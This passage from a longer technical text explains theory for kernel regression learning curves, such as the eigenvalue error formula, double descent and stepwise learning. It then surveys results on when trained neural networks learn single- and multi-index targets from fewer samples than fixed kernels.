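Σ_j μ_j/(μ_j + κ) + nρ/κ = n.

On average, the fitted function then contains a fraction

L_j = μ_j/(μ_j + κ)

of the target's component along eigenfunction e_j. The expected squared error on new, equally noisy labels is

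E = n/(n − Σ_j L_j²) × (Σ_j (1 − L_j)² c_j² + V).

Subtracting V gives the error relative to the true target.

The threshold between learned and unlearned eigenfunctions is now κ, instead of ρ as in the previous section. The first sum is the effective dimension D(κ), so κ = ρ/(1 − D(κ)/n). When n is much larger than the effective dimension, κ is close to ρ and the earlier calculation is accurate. When ρ is zero, κ is still positive, because n examples cannot determine infinitely many coefficients.

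The bracket is the sum of the noise and the part of the target that the kernel has not learned. An eigenfunction with eigenvalue zero, such as cos 3φ for a network without biases, has L_j = 0 and acts as noise at every sample size. The factor in front of the bracket, called the overfitting factor, is at least 1 and equals the test error when the labels are pure noise of variance 1.

### Where the formula comes from

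Simon and colleagues start from a conservation law for kernel regression without a ridge penalty. When the kernel is trained on labels given by one eigenfunction, the fit contains some fraction of that eigenfunction. If this is repeated for every eigenfunction on the same n inputs, the fractions add up to exactly n.

The law holds because the fit is linear in the labels, so a matrix T turns the target coefficients into the fitted ones. The fractions are the diagonal entries of T, and their sum equals Σ_i λ_i/(λ_i + nρ), where the λ_i are the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix H. Without a ridge, every term is 1 and the sum is n, and adding a ridge makes the sum smaller. A kernel that learns one function better must therefore learn others worse.

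This gives a lower bound on the error for the product of all d input bits. For odd d and any kernel that treats all directions alike, at least 2^(d−1) functions share the budget of n, and the full product gets the smallest share. That share is at most n/2^(d−1), so the error is at least (1 − n/2^(d−1))² when n is at most 2^(d−1). With 21 bits, reaching an error of 0.25 takes at least 524,288 examples.

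To find the learned fraction of each eigenfunction e_j, we separate its contribution to H by writing H = H' + μ_j vvᵀ, where v lists the values of e_j on the training inputs. A standard matrix identity gives the fraction exactly as μ_j/(μ_j + κ_j), with 1/κ_j = vᵀ(H' + nρI)⁻¹v. We then approximate the values of the eigenfunctions on the training inputs as independent Gaussian draws. This makes 1/κ_j close to the trace of (H + nρI)⁻¹ for every j, so we can use one value κ for all the κ_j. Multiplying that trace by nρ gives n minus the sum of the learned fractions, which is the equation for κ.

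The overfitting factor comes from the variance of the fitted coefficients. In the previous section, label noise gave each coefficient a variance of V L_j²/n. Simon and colleagues find E L_j²/n instead, with the total error in place of V, because the unlearned parts of the target disturb the estimates just as noise does. Adding up the squared bias, the noise and these variances gives

E = Σ_j (1 − L_j)² c_j² + V + E Σ_j L_j²/n,

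and solving for E gives the formula.

Bordelon and colleagues reached the same result in two other ways. The first adds training examples one at a time and follows the average change, approximating the average of a ratio by the ratio of the averages. The second is the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics for averaging over random systems.

### A worked example

Take a kernel with three groups of eigenfunctions:

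- Group A has 10 eigenfunctions with eigenvalue 0.02.
- Group B has 1,000 with eigenvalue 0.0002.
- Group C has 100,000 with eigenvalue 0.000001.

The eigenvalues sum to 1/2, as they do for the two-layer kernel. The target has mean square 1, of which 70% is in group A and 30% is in group B. There is no ridge penalty.

For 1,000 examples, the equation for κ is

0.2/(0.02 + κ) + 0.2/(0.0002 + κ) + 0.1/(0.000001 + κ) = 1,000,

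which gives κ = 0.000202. The kernel learns 99% of each component in group A, 50% in group B and 0.5% in group C. The squares of these fractions add up to 260 over all the eigenfunctions, so the overfitting factor is 1,000/740 = 1.35. The unlearned part of the target is 0.7 × 0.01² + 0.3 × 0.50² = 0.076, and the error without noise is 1.35 × 0.076 = 0.10.

| Examples | κ | Learned, group A | Learned, group B | Overfitting factor | Error, no noise | Error, V = 0.1 |
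|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.00315 | 86% | 6% | 1.12 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 0.000202 | 99% | 50% | 1.35 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 10,000 | 0.0000101 | 99.95% | 95% | 1.21 | 0.0008 | 0.022 |

Group C contains none of the target, but at 1,000 examples it accounts for almost half of the budget. It contributes about 0.1/κ to the equation, the same as a ridge penalty with nρ = 0.1. Without group C, the kernel would have only 1,010 eigenfunctions, so at 1,010 examples every L_j would be 1, the denominator of the overfitting factor would be zero, and any label noise would make the predicted error infinite. The error would fall, climb to this peak and then fall again, a pattern researchers call double descent.

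### Steps on a high-dimensional sphere

For inputs spread uniformly over a sphere, the eigenvalues also come in groups, one for each degree. The next table applies the formula to the two-layer kernel without biases in 100 dimensions, with no noise and no ridge. Each target has mean square 1 and a single degree, so always predicting zero would give an error of 1.

| Examples | Linear target | Degree 2 | Degree 4 |
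|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.45 | 1.16 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.93 | 1.17 |
| 10,000 | 0.00004 | 0.13 | 1.34 |
| 100,000 | below 10⁻⁶ | 0.0009 | 1.04 |
| 10 million | below 10⁻⁶ | below 10⁻⁶ | 0.35 |

The error for a mixed target is the weighted average of the columns. If half of the target is linear and half has degree 2, the error is 0.80 at 100 examples, 0.47 at 1,000 and 0.06 at 10,000. The error stays near 0.5 while the kernel has learned the linear half but little of the degree-2 half.

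Several entries are above 1, so training on a few examples can give a larger error than training on none. This happens because kernel regression wrongly fits part of a high-degree target with lower-degree functions, which it fits more readily. Simon and colleagues show that without a ridge, the error rises from the first example for any eigenfunction with an eigenvalue below Σ_j μ_j²/(2Σ_j μ_j). This threshold is about 0.0006 here, and the eigenvalues for all degrees from 2 upwards are below it.

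Ghorbani, Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari proved that the steps become sharp as d grows. The theorem, as Li and colleagues state it, covers smooth kernels that depend only on x·x' and have positive coefficients at every power. If n grows as a power of d strictly between d^k and d^(k+1), the error of a fit with a small enough ridge penalty approaches the part of the target above degree k. No combination of the n functions K(x_i,x) does better. Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari extended the result to other input distributions whose eigenfunctions rarely take extreme values. In *A Kernel Analysis of Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Canatar and Pehlevan use a similar rule for any kernel with widely separated eigenvalues. Under their rule, the error is roughly the share of the target outside the learned eigenfunctions.

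For d = 100, the theorem's ranges are:

- 100 to 10,000 examples for the linear part,
- 10,000 to 1 million for everything up to degree 2,
- 1 million to 100 million for everything up to degree 3.

In practice, each step comes somewhat earlier, when n passes the number of harmonics of that degree (roughly 5,000, 170,000 and 4.4 million for degrees 2, 3 and 4). Bordelon and colleagues show that once n is well past a step, the remaining error at that degree falls as 1/n². These limits apply to fixed features, and networks whose features change during training can learn some high-degree targets from far fewer examples.

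Noise can add a peak to each step. *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* shows that two ratios determine the shape of the error curve while the kernel is learning degree k:

- The effective ridge is nρ plus the summed eigenvalues of all higher degrees, divided by the summed eigenvalues of degree k.
- The effective noise is V plus the target's mean square in all higher degrees, divided by its mean square in degree k.

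The error is lowest when the two are equal. For the linear part in 100 dimensions, the effective ridge of an exact fit is about 1, because linear functions account for half of the eigenvalue sum. An exact fit is therefore best if the noise and the higher-degree parts together are as large as the linear part. More data temporarily raises the error only if their total is more than about three times the linear part.

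For an exact fit in 100 dimensions, the formula predicts that label noise adds 0.17V to the error at 1,000 examples, 0.34V at 10,000 and 0.05V at 100,000. Li and colleagues report a matching theorem for n between d^k and d^(k+1), in which the added error is of order d^k/n + n/d^(k+1). This error is smallest when n is midway between d^k and d^(k+1) on a logarithmic scale, and it does not vanish at either endpoint.

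### Power-law learning curves

In low dimensions, the eigenvalues follow a power law instead of forming widely separated groups. Let μ_j = j^(−β) and c_j² = j^(−a), with β and a above 1, and assume no noise and no ridge. The effective dimension is then Cκ^(−1/β), with C = (π/β)/sin(π/β) as before. Setting it equal to n gives κ = (C/n)^β, so the kernel learns roughly the first n/C eigenfunctions.

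The eigenfunctions beyond that point contribute Σ j^(−a) over j > n/C to the error, which is of order n^(−(a−1)). The earlier ones contribute about κ² Σ j^(2β−a) over j < n/C. If a is below 2β + 1, the last terms dominate this sum and the result is again of order n^(−(a−1)). If a is larger, the sum converges and the contribution is of order κ², or n^(−2β). The overfitting factor tends to a constant, β. The error therefore falls as

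n^(−min(a−1, 2β)),

the exponent that Bordelon and colleagues give. If nρ stays at a fixed positive value, κ shrinks only as 1/n and the exponent is smaller by a factor of β.

In the notation of the source condition, a − 1 corresponds to sβ. The error falls as n^(−sβ) without noise, for s up to 2, and as n^(−sβ/(sβ+1)) with noisy labels. On the circle with biases, where β = 2, the error for a square wave falls as n^(−1) without noise and n^(−0.5) with noise. For a triangle wave, the rates are n^(−3) and n^(−0.75).

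Simple geometry confirms the noiseless exponents. In one dimension, an exact fit is nearly straight between neighbouring training points, which are about 1/n apart. Near a jump in the target, the error is of order 1 across one gap, so the mean squared error is of order 1/n. Near a kink, the error is of order 1/n across one gap, which gives n^(−3). For a smooth target, the error is of order 1/n² everywhere, which gives n^(−4), the limit set by 2β.

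With noisy labels, the formula overestimates the effect of noise by 50%. Its overfitting factor of 2 implies that noise adds V to the error of an exact fit, but the true increase, from the previous section, is 2V/3.

### Assumptions and proofs

The one-dimensional error shows the limits of treating eigenfunctions as independent Gaussian variables. On the circle, cos kφ and sin kφ are dependent, since their squares add to 1 at every input. Simon and colleagues cite work by Tomasini and colleagues on another noisy low-dimensional setting where the assumption does not quite hold.

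The assumption works best when many eigenfunctions have similar eigenvalues, because departures from it then tend to average out. Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025) note in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* that the formula is exact only in a limit where n and the number of eigenfunctions in each eigenvalue range grow in proportion.

Statisticians have proved equivalent formulas for linear regression on high-dimensional features with Gaussian-like tails. For kernels, Simon and colleagues list several proofs of the Gaussian assumption in specific high-dimensional settings. Li and colleagues cite two more general efforts to cover kernel regression under mild assumptions, by Barzilai and Shamir (2023) and by Misiakiewicz and Saeed (2024).

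### Tests on images and wide networks

Bordelon and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks with 10,000 hidden units on targets of a single degree in 30 dimensions, and the test errors matched the predicted curves. The predictions also matched the test errors of four-layer networks with only 500 units per hidden layer. These networks needed more than 200 examples to learn degree-2 targets and did not learn degree-4 targets at all at the sample sizes tested.

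The kernel's eigenfunctions are not known for real images, so the eigenvalues and target coefficients were computed from a kernel matrix of 8,000 MNIST digits. These values were then used to predict the test error after training on part of that set. The prediction matched the test error of both kernel regression and a trained network.

*Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment* used the two-layer kernel to compare two tasks, telling 0s from 1s and telling 8s from 9s. The eigenvalues were nearly the same for both tasks, but the labels for 0 and 1 lay more along the leading eigenfunctions, and the error on that task fell faster, as the formula predicted. Results with a Gaussian kernel also matched the theory on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

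The same paper proves that, when the labels have no noise, target A has lower relative error than target B at every sample size if, for every j, the first j eigenfunctions contain at least as large a share of A as of B.

The test error of a finite-width network eventually departs from the formula as the sample size grows. With 50,000 hidden units, 25-dimensional inputs and a linear target, a two-layer network followed the predicted curve up to a certain sample size, beyond which random variation due to the finite width dominated the error. Simon and colleagues nevertheless found good agreement on smaller problems with much narrower networks. Their networks had four hidden layers of 500 units and were tested on synthetic data and on pairs of MNIST and CIFAR-10 classes. In one experiment, the agreement persisted down to a width of 20.

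The formula also accounts for Nakkiran and colleagues' finding that a network's test error after a given number of training steps hardly depends on the size of the training set until the network fits its data. Stopping at time t acts like a ridge penalty of 1/t. Let κ_0 be the value of κ without a ridge. While t is well below 1/κ_0, κ is about 1/t, so more data makes little difference. Once t is well above 1/κ_0, κ stays near κ_0, so only more data reduces the error.

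For eigenvalues j^(−1.5), 1/κ_0 is about 8,400 with 1,000 examples and 270,000 with 10,000, so the two error curves should separate around t = 8,400. Simon and colleagues tested the idea with kernel regression on two-class MNIST. The curves for different sample sizes overlapped at first and separated near the predicted times, much like those of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10.

### Predictions from raw data statistics

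These predictions need the eigenvalues of a large kernel matrix, and computing them takes about as much work as running the regression. Karkada and colleagues avoid this step by predicting the error from the covariance of the inputs and a polynomial expansion of the target.

Let γ_i be the variance of the inputs along their i-th principal direction and z_i the coordinate in that direction, rescaled to variance 1. Karkada and colleagues propose that the eigenfunctions are approximately products of Hermite polynomials in the z_i. These are the polynomials z, (z² − 1)/√2 and so on, which are uncorrelated when z is Gaussian. The eigenvalue of a product of total degree k is approximately

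k! a_k × (the product of the γ_i, each raised to the degree in z_i),

where a_k is the coefficient of (x·x')^k in the kernel's power series for inputs of typical length. If all the variances equal 1/d, this becomes k! a_k/d^k, the earlier result for the sphere.

Unequal input variances change the order in which a kernel learns functions. For a Gaussian kernel of width 4, exp(−‖x − x'‖²/32), and inputs of typical length 1 with variances γ_1 = 0.2 and γ_50 = 0.001, the quadratic function of z_1 has an eigenvalue 2.5 times that of the linear function z_50, so the kernel learns the quadratic function first. Treating images as equally variable in every direction gave poor predictions.

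Karkada and colleagues proved the approximation for Gaussian inputs in two limits, a very wide Gaussian kernel and a power series whose coefficients fall very fast. To apply it to images, they estimated the target's coefficients on 30,000 polynomials from 80,000 labelled images. Because images are not exactly Gaussian, the polynomials overlap, and the method removes the overlaps one polynomial at a time. The resulting coefficients work for any kernel of this type.

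The predictions were tested on images of house numbers (SVHN), small ImageNet photographs and CIFAR-5m, a set of over 5 million synthetic images resembling CIFAR-10. The tasks included distinguishing vehicles from animals and even digits from odd ones. The predicted curves closely followed the measured ones for Gaussian and Laplace kernels and for ReLU tangent kernels. For single-polynomial targets, the method also predicted the number of examples needed to reach an error of 0.5, including the constant factor.

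The approximation breaks down in three situations:

- **Narrow kernels.** High-degree terms are then no longer small compared with low-degree ones.
- **Few effective directions.** Kernels with a kink, such as the Laplace and ReLU kernels, need inputs of nearly equal length. In practice (Σ_i γ_i)²/Σ_i γ_i² has to be about 20 or more. Unprocessed CIFAR-5m images have a value of only about 9, so for these kernels the experiments first made the variances more equal and scaled each image to length 1.
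- **Inputs far from Gaussian.** Agreement was worse on MNIST than on CIFAR-10 or SVHN, and worst on a table of mushroom attributes.

For kernels with a kink, the predicted eigenvalues also grow again at high degrees, so the calculation has to stop at a degree between about 5 and 10. Wortsman and Loureiro (2025) independently proved bounds on the eigenvalues for Gaussian inputs with unequal variances, and these agree with the proposed values. Nobody has yet found a condition that guarantees the predictions and provably holds for real images.

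## Targets that trained networks learn with fewer samples than the kernel

A single-index model is a target that depends on only one direction in the input space, g(x) = h(u·x), where u is an unknown unit vector and h is a function of one variable. Specifying u takes only d − 1 numbers, so in principle about d examples are enough to find it. The tangent kernel needs about d^k/k! examples if h has degree k, because its features stay fixed. A trained network can turn its hidden weights towards u, and then it only has to learn a function of one variable.

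### Why fixed features are expensive

Suppose the inputs are uniform over the sphere, and let g be a spherical harmonic of degree k that depends only on u·x and has mean square 1. After training on n examples, the kernel's prediction is a combination of the n functions K(x_i,x), none of which depends on u. These functions span at most n dimensions, while the space of degree-k harmonics has N(k) dimensions. Averaged over all directions u, the n functions can therefore capture at most a fraction n/N(k) of g's mean square, and the average squared error is at least 1 − n/N(k).

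A rotation-invariant kernel depends only on the lengths of two inputs and the angle between them, so no direction is easier to learn than any other and the bound holds for every u. In 100 dimensions there are 4.4 million harmonics of degree 4. With 100,000 examples, the error is therefore at least 0.98, which is at best slightly better than always predicting zero.

*Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2019) proves the theorem behind the stepwise learning described in the previous section. For example, the theorem implies that, with inputs scaled to length √d, a rotation-invariant kernel learns nothing about x_1³ − 3x_1 until n is close to d³, even though this target depends on a single coordinate. The theorem covers the tangent kernels of fully connected networks of any depth, so adding layers does not help in the kernel regime. *How rotational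 invariance of common kernels prevents generalization in high dimensions* (Donhauser, Wu and Yang, 2021) shows that the bias towards low-degree polynomials also holds for a wide range of input distributions.

A dimension-counting argument also applies to features that do not come from a rotation-invariant kernel. Yehudai and Shamir (2019), in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, start with a linear target u·x and features w_i·x with weight vectors w_i in random directions. Any linear combination of at most d/2 such features has squared error at least 1/4 with overwhelming probability, because u almost certainly lies far from the span of the w_i.

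Their main theorem shows that, for Gaussian inputs, a combination of fixed features can approximate a single ReLU neuron to a squared error of 1/50 only if the number of features times the largest output weight is exponential in d. The proof adds up about 6d² ReLU neurons to form a wave along one direction. A wave in a random direction has an exponentially small correlation with any fixed function, so moderately many features with moderate weights cannot approximate it. If the features approximated every neuron in the sum well, they would also approximate the wave, so they must fail on at least one neuron.

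The standard in this theorem is very strict, because the neuron's weight vector has length d³ and an error of 1/50 is tiny compared with the size of the target. A neuron with a weight vector of length 1 is a less extreme target. For it, the result of Ghorbani and colleagues (2019) implies that a kernel with between d and d² examples misses the part of the ReLU above degree 1, which is 18% of its mean square. With between d² and d⁴ examples, the kernel misses the part above degree 2, which is 2.3%, since ReLU has no degree-3 part. By comparison, gradient descent on a single neuron learns the target from about d log d examples, according to a proof cited in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2020).

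### The first large gradient step

When the network's output starts at zero, the first gradient step follows the correlation between the target and the gradient features. In the kernel regime, this step is too small to change those features. Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, analysed a larger first step for Gaussian inputs, with the sample size n, input dimension d and width m growing in proportion.

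They use a smooth activation with a non-zero average slope, which is about 0.61 for tanh. Replacing the activation's derivative by this average makes the gradient for a unit with output weight a proportional to

a × (1/n) Σ_i y_i x_i.

All units then move along the same vector, the sample correlation between labels and inputs, by amounts proportional to their output weights. Ba and colleagues prove that the rest of the gradient is relatively small, so the step adds a nearly rank-one term to the matrix of hidden weights.

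For a single-index target with direction u, the true correlation between label and input is a vector along u. Its squared length is the mean square of the target's linear part. Sampling error adds a random vector whose squared length is d/n times the mean square of the labels. If the target has mean square 1, half of it linear, and there are four examples per input dimension (n = 4d), the two squared lengths are 0.5 and 0.25, so the squared cosine between the sample correlation and u is 2/3.

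The random starting weights are a second source of noise. For tanh units with m = d, the theorem of Ba and colleagues implies that the leading singular vector of the new weights has no overlap with u if the step size is below 1.9. The squared cosine between the two vectors is 0.57 at a step size of 5 and approaches 2/3 as the step size grows.

Whether this alignment helps with non-linear targets depends on how far each unit moves. The m weight vectors start with length about 1. Adding a rank-one term of norm 1 is enough to change the leading singular vector of the weight matrix, but it moves each unit by only about 1/√m. Refitting the output weights by ridge regression on fresh examples then gives a lower error than the starting features would, but still cannot beat the best linear predictor. A step √m times larger moves each unit by about its own length. For certain targets, the refitted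 network's error then falls below the lower bound that applies to all rotation-invariant kernels when n is proportional to d.

### A quartic target with a quadratic part

The rank-one term above comes from the target's linear part. Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent*, showed how a ReLU network can find the direction from a quadratic part instead. One of their examples, with z = u·x, is

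g(x) = (z² − 1)/2 + (z⁴ − 6z² + 3)/(4√3).

The two terms are Hermite polynomials of degrees 2 and 4. Each has mean square 1/2 under Gaussian inputs, and they are uncorrelated.

Take a hidden unit whose weight vector w has length 1. Its first gradient is proportional to the average of g(x)x over the inputs on which it is active. Expanding this average in powers of u·w gives

(u·w)u/√(2π) + smaller terms.

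The coefficient of this leading term is the average second derivative of the target, which is 1 here and comes entirely from the quadratic part. Since u·w is typically about 1/√d, the leading term has length about 0.4/√d, and the remaining terms are of order 1/d or smaller. The population gradient of almost every unit therefore points along u or −u.

Averaging over n examples adds a random error of length about √(d/(2n)). This length equals the signal's when n = πd², which is about 31,000 examples in 100 dimensions. Label noise would increase the number of examples, but that number would still grow as d².

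The training procedure has three stages:

1. Damian and colleagues first subtract the best constant and linear fit from the labels, then take one large gradient step on the hidden weights. They choose the weight decay so that this step erases the starting weights, leaving only the gradient.
2. They draw new random biases for the units. The hidden units now compute functions of the form σ(cz + b), with different values of c and b.
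3. They train only the output weights, with weight decay. This is again a kernel-like method with fixed features, but the features now depend almost entirely on z.

More generally, let g be a polynomial of degree k in r hidden directions. If its average matrix of second derivatives has rank r, so that the quadratic part involves every hidden direction, the procedure needs on the order of d²r + dr^k examples, compared with d^k for the kernel. Drawing new examples for the third stage reduces the second term to r^k.

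For the quartic target, the exponents are 2 and 4. In 1,000 dimensions, πd² is about 3 million examples, while d⁴/24, the approximate number of degree-4 harmonics, is about 42 billion.

The kernel also learns the quadratic part of g from about d²/2 examples. Its predictions then depend on u, but its features do not, so it cannot use what it has learned about u to fit the quartic part. In a small experiment by Damian and colleagues with d = 10, the tangent kernel and a random-feature model fitted only the quadratic part, leaving a squared error of 0.5. The network's error fell from 1 to nearly zero without levelling off at 0.5, even with only 100 hidden units.

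To test whether the hidden weights had learned the direction, another experiment trained the network on a target with a quadratic part, then retrained only the output weights on a different target, proportional to z³ − 3z. When the first task used at least d² examples, the error on the second began to fall after a handful of examples. With far fewer pretraining examples, the second task needed about d³ examples, as it would with a kernel.

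### Targets that stay hard for one-pass training

If a target has neither a linear nor a quadratic part, the first gradient contains very little information about u. The information exponent p measures this. It is the lowest degree above zero with a non-zero coefficient in the Hermite expansion of h. The exponent is 1 for a ReLU, 2 for the quartic target above and 4 for z⁴ − 6z² + 3 alone.

One-pass stochastic gradient descent uses each example for a single step and then discards it. To calculate how many examples it needs when p is above 2, let α = u·w be the overlap between a unit's weight vector, kept at length 1, and the hidden direction. At the start, α is about 1/√d.

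With step size η, the target increases α by about ηα^(p−1) per step. But the gradient on one example has squared length of order d, nearly all of it in irrelevant directions. Rescaling w to length 1 after the step therefore shrinks α by about η²dα. For α to grow, η must be below α^(p−2)/d, which is d^(−p/2) at the start. The number of steps before α grows appreciably is about

1/(ηα^(p−2)) = d^(p/2) × d^((p−2)/2) = d^(p−1).

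*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) credits the d^(p−1) result to Ben Arous and colleagues. For a target of pure degree p, this is only one factor of d fewer examples than the kernel needs. For p = 1 or 2, about d examples are enough, up to logarithmic factors.

A single large step is even worse on such a target. The signal from a pure degree-p target has length of order d^(−(p−1)/2) and the sampling error is √(d/n), so separating the two takes d^p examples, the same power of d as for the kernel.

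Damian and colleagues also proved a lower bound for algorithms that use the labels only through averages of the form E[y q(x)], which include gradient descent on the population squared loss. Two degree-p Hermite targets with hidden directions u and v have correlation (u·v)^p. Very many directions have pairwise inner products of about 1/√d, so such an algorithm has to distinguish many nearly uncorrelated targets. If the averages have errors of about 1/√n, the algorithm needs at least d^(p/2) examples. This conversion to a sample size is heuristic, as it was for the theorem of Malach and colleagues.

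### Reusing examples and changing the loss

The lower bound no longer applies if the algorithm can use a non-linear function of the label. For example, the target z⁴ − 6z² + 3 has zero correlation with z² − 1. Its sign is positive when |z| is below 0.74 or above 2.33 and negative in between, and the average of this sign times (z² − 1) is −0.65. Replacing each label with its sign therefore lowers the information exponent from 4 to 2.

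The generative exponent p* is the lowest information exponent that any such transformation of the label can achieve. For a polynomial h, p* is 2 if h is even and 1 otherwise, regardless of degree.

A network can apply such a transformation without any change to the labels. One way is to take two gradient steps on the same example. The first step adds a multiple of ηyx to the weight vector w, which changes w·x by a multiple of ηy‖x‖². Since ‖x‖² is about d, a step size of order 1/d changes w·x by an amount of order y. The second gradient contains σ'(w·x), so it depends non-linearly on y. With a much smaller step size the change in w·x is negligible, which is why the learning rate matters in *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025). Outside the favourable range of learning rates, the information exponent again determines how many samples are needed.

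Another way is to change the loss. At zero output, the derivative of the squared loss is proportional to the label, while that of the absolute error depends only on the label's sign. The Huber loss is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, so its derivative at zero output is proportional to the label up to a threshold and has constant magnitude beyond it.

Training that uses each example twice needs about d^(p*−1) examples, or d if that is larger. The best known algorithm reduces this to d^(p*/2), again with a minimum of d. *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (2026) proves that a gradient-based method for training a two-layer network needs only this smaller number of examples for every generative exponent p*. Up to logarithmic factors, that number matches the lower bound for statistical query algorithms, which use only approximate averages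 over the data. The method perturbs the weights during training, so the result does not apply to ordinary gradient descent.

The table compares the two quartic targets, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Method | Quadratic and quartic parts | Quartic part only |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation-invariant kernel | d⁴ | d⁴ |
| One large step on squared loss, then refit | d² | d⁴ |
| One-pass SGD on squared loss | d | d³ |
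| Each example used twice | d | d |

### Several hidden directions

A target may depend on several directions, some of which become visible only after the network has found others. On inputs of random bits ±1, take

g(x) = x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3.

Only x_1 correlates with g on its own. The gradient for a unit's weight on x_2 contains the average of g(x)x_2σ'(w·x), and the second term of g contributes the average of x_1σ'(w·x) to it. This contribution is small at first because σ'(w·x) hardly depends on x_1. Once the linear term has increased the weight on x_1, the contribution is no longer small and the weight on x_2 starts to grow. The weight on x_3 then grows in the same way.

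A target has the staircase property if it allows the network to add one new coordinate at a time in this way. Damian and colleagues report that, in concurrent work, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz identified a version of this property as the condition for learning from a number of examples proportional to d. With 1,000 bits, a kernel needs about 170 million examples to learn the product x_1x_2x_3, even when the other two terms are present.

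The leap of a target is the largest number of new coordinates that the network has to learn at once when it learns the target's terms in the most favourable order. It is 1 for the sum above, 2 for x_1 + x_1x_2x_3 and 3 for x_1x_2x_3 alone. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit*, cite a guarantee that a target of leap L can be learned from order d^L examples.

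The staircase condition depends on the training method. Damian and colleagues point out that the analysis behind it starts the hidden weights at zero, which hinders feature learning. The product of two bits violates the condition, but other work shows that two-layer networks can learn a noisy version of this product from on the order of d examples.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer network can learn many polynomials of several hidden directions from d^(1+o(1)) Gaussian examples, meaning that the exponent approaches 1 as d grows. They start with very small weights and an activation whose slope is zero at the origin. Each gradient step then approximately multiplies every hidden weight vector by the matrix

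M = (1/n) Σ_i t_i x_i x_iᵀ,

where t_i is the derivative of the loss at zero output, a transformed version of the label. Repeated multiplication by a matrix amplifies the directions with the largest eigenvalues.

Scale M so that its eigenvalues along the hidden directions lie between 1/c and 1. Sampling noise produces eigenvalues of about √(d/n) in the other directions. A random starting vector has a component of about 1/√d along each hidden direction, so after T steps the weakest of these has size c^(−T)/√d, while the noise has size (d/n)^(T/2). The hidden component is the larger one if

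n > c²d^(1+1/T).

For T = 1, this gives the d² sample requirement of Damian and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that a single step cannot improve on it. More steps suppress the noise, but they also make the strongest hidden direction dominate the weakest, which adds a second requirement of d ln(d) T²c^(2T). In the theorem, T grows as √(ln d) to balance these two requirements.

The second requirement matters a great deal in moderate dimensions. With d = 1,000, c = 2 and the unknown constants set to 1, the two terms add up to 4.0 million examples for one step, 570,000 for two and 28 million for four. The near-linear rate therefore describes behavior at very large d. In a simulation with a quadratic target in two directions and only four hidden units, the number of examples needed approached d as the dimension increased. This network was trained with Adam, without the special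 schedule.

The theorem excludes targets in which the network can detect some direction only after finding another, even when the labels can be transformed. It therefore covers different kinds of target from the staircase results. Zhang and colleagues say it is unclear whether their method extends to the excluded targets.

### Weight decay and hierarchical targets

*Regularization Matters* (Wei et al., 2018) constructs a classification problem in d dimensions whose label depends on only two coordinates. A two-layer ReLU network that minimises the logistic loss with a small weight penalty learns it from order d examples, while the tangent kernel needs at least order d². The network can separate the classes by a wide margin using four hidden units that point along the relevant coordinates, whereas the kernel's fixed features give a smaller margin. Because margin-based bounds can be loose, the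 paper proves that the kernel needs more data by bounding its error directly. The comparison uses the network with the lowest regularised loss, and finding that network is a separate problem.

In *What Can ResNet Learn Efficiently, Going Beyond Kernels?* (2019), Allen-Zhu and Li studied targets of the form F(x) + αG(F(x)), where F is relatively simple and α is small. A three-layer residual network first learns an approximation of F, then uses that approximation as the input for learning G. A kernel has to learn the composition G(F(x)) directly from x. They proved that for some of these targets the network's test error is much smaller than that of any kernel method trained on the same number of examples.

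*Backward Feature Correction* (2020) states that, when the number of outputs is fixed, the trained network needs order d samples and the kernel needs a higher power of d. With only one output, the earlier theorem gives no separation. The later paper also notes that two rounds of kernel regression could achieve the same result, with the first approximating F and the second taking this approximation as an extra input.

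The kernel's disadvantage comes from its fixed features, and a kernel method that updates its features can avoid it. *Feature learning as alignment* (Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala, 2024) points to iterative methods that fit a kernel, measure which input directions change its predictions most, and adapt the kernel accordingly for the next round. These methods can match fully connected networks.

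### When fixed kernels catch up

Many of these separations rely on conditions that differ from ordinary training. Damian and colleagues train the two layers in sequence, redrawing the biases in between, and leave joint training for future work. Ba and colleagues refit the output weights on fresh data. The results on single-index models also assume Gaussian inputs that vary equally in every direction. This assumption is particularly unfavourable to kernels because the input distribution then contains no information about which directions matter.

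Ghorbani and colleagues (2020) relaxed it. In their model, the target depends on d_0 directions out of d, and the inputs have variance v in each of those directions and variance 1 in all others. They prove that a rotation-invariant kernel then behaves as if the input dimension were

max(d_0, d/v).

This follows from the eigenvalues in the previous section. When the inputs are scaled to length 1, each relevant direction has a variance of about v/(d_0v + d), and a degree-k function of these directions has an eigenvalue proportional to the k-th power of that variance. The kernel therefore needs on the order of (d_0 + d/v)^k examples, and d_0 + d/v is at most twice the maximum above.

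With d = 1,024 and d_0 = 16, the kernel's dimension falls from 1,024 at v = 1 to 128 at v = 8 and 16 at v = 64. For a degree-4 target, the kernel then needs on the order of 10¹², 270 million and 66,000 samples, respectively. At v = 64, it does about as well as it would if the relevant directions were known in advance.

Simulations with these dimensions supported the formula. The tangent kernel's error increased quickly as v decreased, and the error curves for different v nearly coincided after rescaling the sample size by the predicted dimension. A two-layer network with 4,096 hidden units had a much lower error. Its error also increased at small v, though less than the kernel's, and Ghorbani and colleagues do not explain why.

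They suggest that image classification is often close to the favourable case, because low spatial frequencies contain most of the variation in images and most of the information about the label. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of 60,000 training images of clothing, the two-layer network and the kernel methods started with similar accuracy. The researchers then added noise to the high frequencies of both training and test images, which made the inputs vary more equally in all directions. The kernels' accuracy fell much faster than the network's.

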